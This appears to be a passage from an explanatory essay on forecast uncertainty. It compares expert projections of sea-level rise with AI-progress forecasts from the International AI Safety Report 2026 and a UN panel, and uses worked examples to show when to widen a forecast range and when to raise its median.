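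Expert judgement has limits. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that experts tend to be overconfident, as physicists once were about constants such as the speed of light. Testing experts on known quantities may also reveal little about how well they understand an ice-sheet collapse that nobody has observed. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal questioned how an earlier study of the ice sheets combined its experts' answers, and proposed a different method. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended the original and analysed the alternative in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. Because the upper percentiles depend on such choices, 2 metres is better treated as a serious possibility than as a precisely measured one-in-twenty risk.

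### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites the IPCC as an inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, but the AI report's writers decide its content themselves. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gives them only technical feedback.

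Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe recent progress as rapid but uneven. For 2030 they give four scenarios, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help |
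| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on longer computer tasks |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but don't assign them probabilities, and they report "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. A range from stagnation to human-level ability will almost certainly include the outcome, so nobody can score it, and it gives a government little help in deciding how much to prepare for each possibility.

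In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about whether AI will reach that level than about what would follow.

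The 2026 edition's numerical forecasts soon looked too low. In February, it quoted the LEAP experts' median forecast of 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and their forecast for 2030, and AI had passed both by September. Because the edition was repeating the panel's forecasts, this miss adds no new evidence of bias.

Bengio and colleagues also extended METR's measurements of software tasks. AI systems could then complete 30-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and this length had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, tasks of about three hours would take another 18 months:

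30 minutes × 2^(18/7) ≈ 178 minutes

That means mid-2027, counting from December 2025, when the edition stopped taking in new evidence. AI had passed that task length in METR's tests by May 2026. Bengio and colleagues presented the trend as conditional, and their fastest scenario allowed for acceleration, so their range was wide enough even though the extrapolation was too slow.

These numbers could support a charge of undue caution, but nobody seems to have accused the 2026 edition of that, or directly of alarmism. The clearest complaint is about an earlier version. Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, included a section of differing views, where Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the advisory panel, objected that the tone was "excessively negative". His objection was to the presentation, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that some forecasts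 of AI's abilities were too low.

The 2026 edition warns that policymakers could underestimate abilities that emerge quickly or overreact to technical advances that have little practical use. It recommends planning for several scenarios. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that the report now has shorter updates between editions because a yearly report couldn't keep pace. Frequent updates can reduce errors without anyone having to guess the size of a bias.

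A second body, the United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI, now aims to be to AI what the IPCC is to global warming, according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI*. In its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel promises an analysis without undue optimism or pessimism and observes that AI is outpacing earlier expert assessments. For the same kind of software tasks, it cites a doubling time of four to seven months for task length. Over a year, a seven-month doubling multiplies task length by 3.3 and a four-month doubling multiplies it by 8. Over four years, the factors are about 116 and 4,096. The panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report that progress is fast isn't fully independent, since Bengio also co-chairs the panel.

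### When to widen the range instead

Widening is the better response when forecasts have missed by a lot in both directions, or when a forecast leaves out something unlikely but large. Take a sea-level forecast shaped like a bell curve, with a median of 50 cm and a standard deviation of 20 cm. Its 95th percentile is 83 cm. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an ice-sheet process missing from the forecast will add another 80 cm:

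| | Original forecast | With the missing process |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 50 cm | 53 cm |
| Average | 50 cm | 58 cm |
| 95th percentile | 83 cm | 130 cm |

The median hardly changes, but the 95th percentile rises by 47 cm, to 130 cm. Shifting the whole forecast up by 47 cm would give the same 95th percentile, but it would also raise the median to 97 cm, which is far too high for anyone who needs the most probable outcome.

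A company deciding when to resurface a coastal road may need only the median, while the designer of a flood barrier needs the upper tail. A US government page of *Frequently Asked Questions* on sea level recommends preparing for many outcomes with adaptable strategies when that tail is very uncertain. For example, an engineer could build a sea wall on foundations wide enough to support a higher wall later.

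A wider range can also be a reason to expect more damage, even if the median forecast is right. Suppose damage grows with the square of sea-level rise. Average damage is then proportional to the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation:

Standard deviation of 20 cm: 50² + 20² = 2,900

Standard deviation of 30 cm: 50² + 30² = 3,400

Expected damage rises by 17% even though the expected sea level stays the same. Official estimates may therefore understate climate damage even if the central projections are unbiased.

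Raising the median makes more sense when the same forecasters have repeatedly missed in one direction on similar questions and the cause probably persists. The LEAP panel's benchmark forecasts come closest to meeting these conditions, since AI reached or nearly reached several of them far earlier than the panel expected. These misses are related, so a reader should add only part of the average error to the panel's next benchmark forecast. The same reasoning does not justify raising the panel's forecasts of driverless taxis. When a company leader names a date for a breakthrough, a later date is more likely, judging by the record so far.
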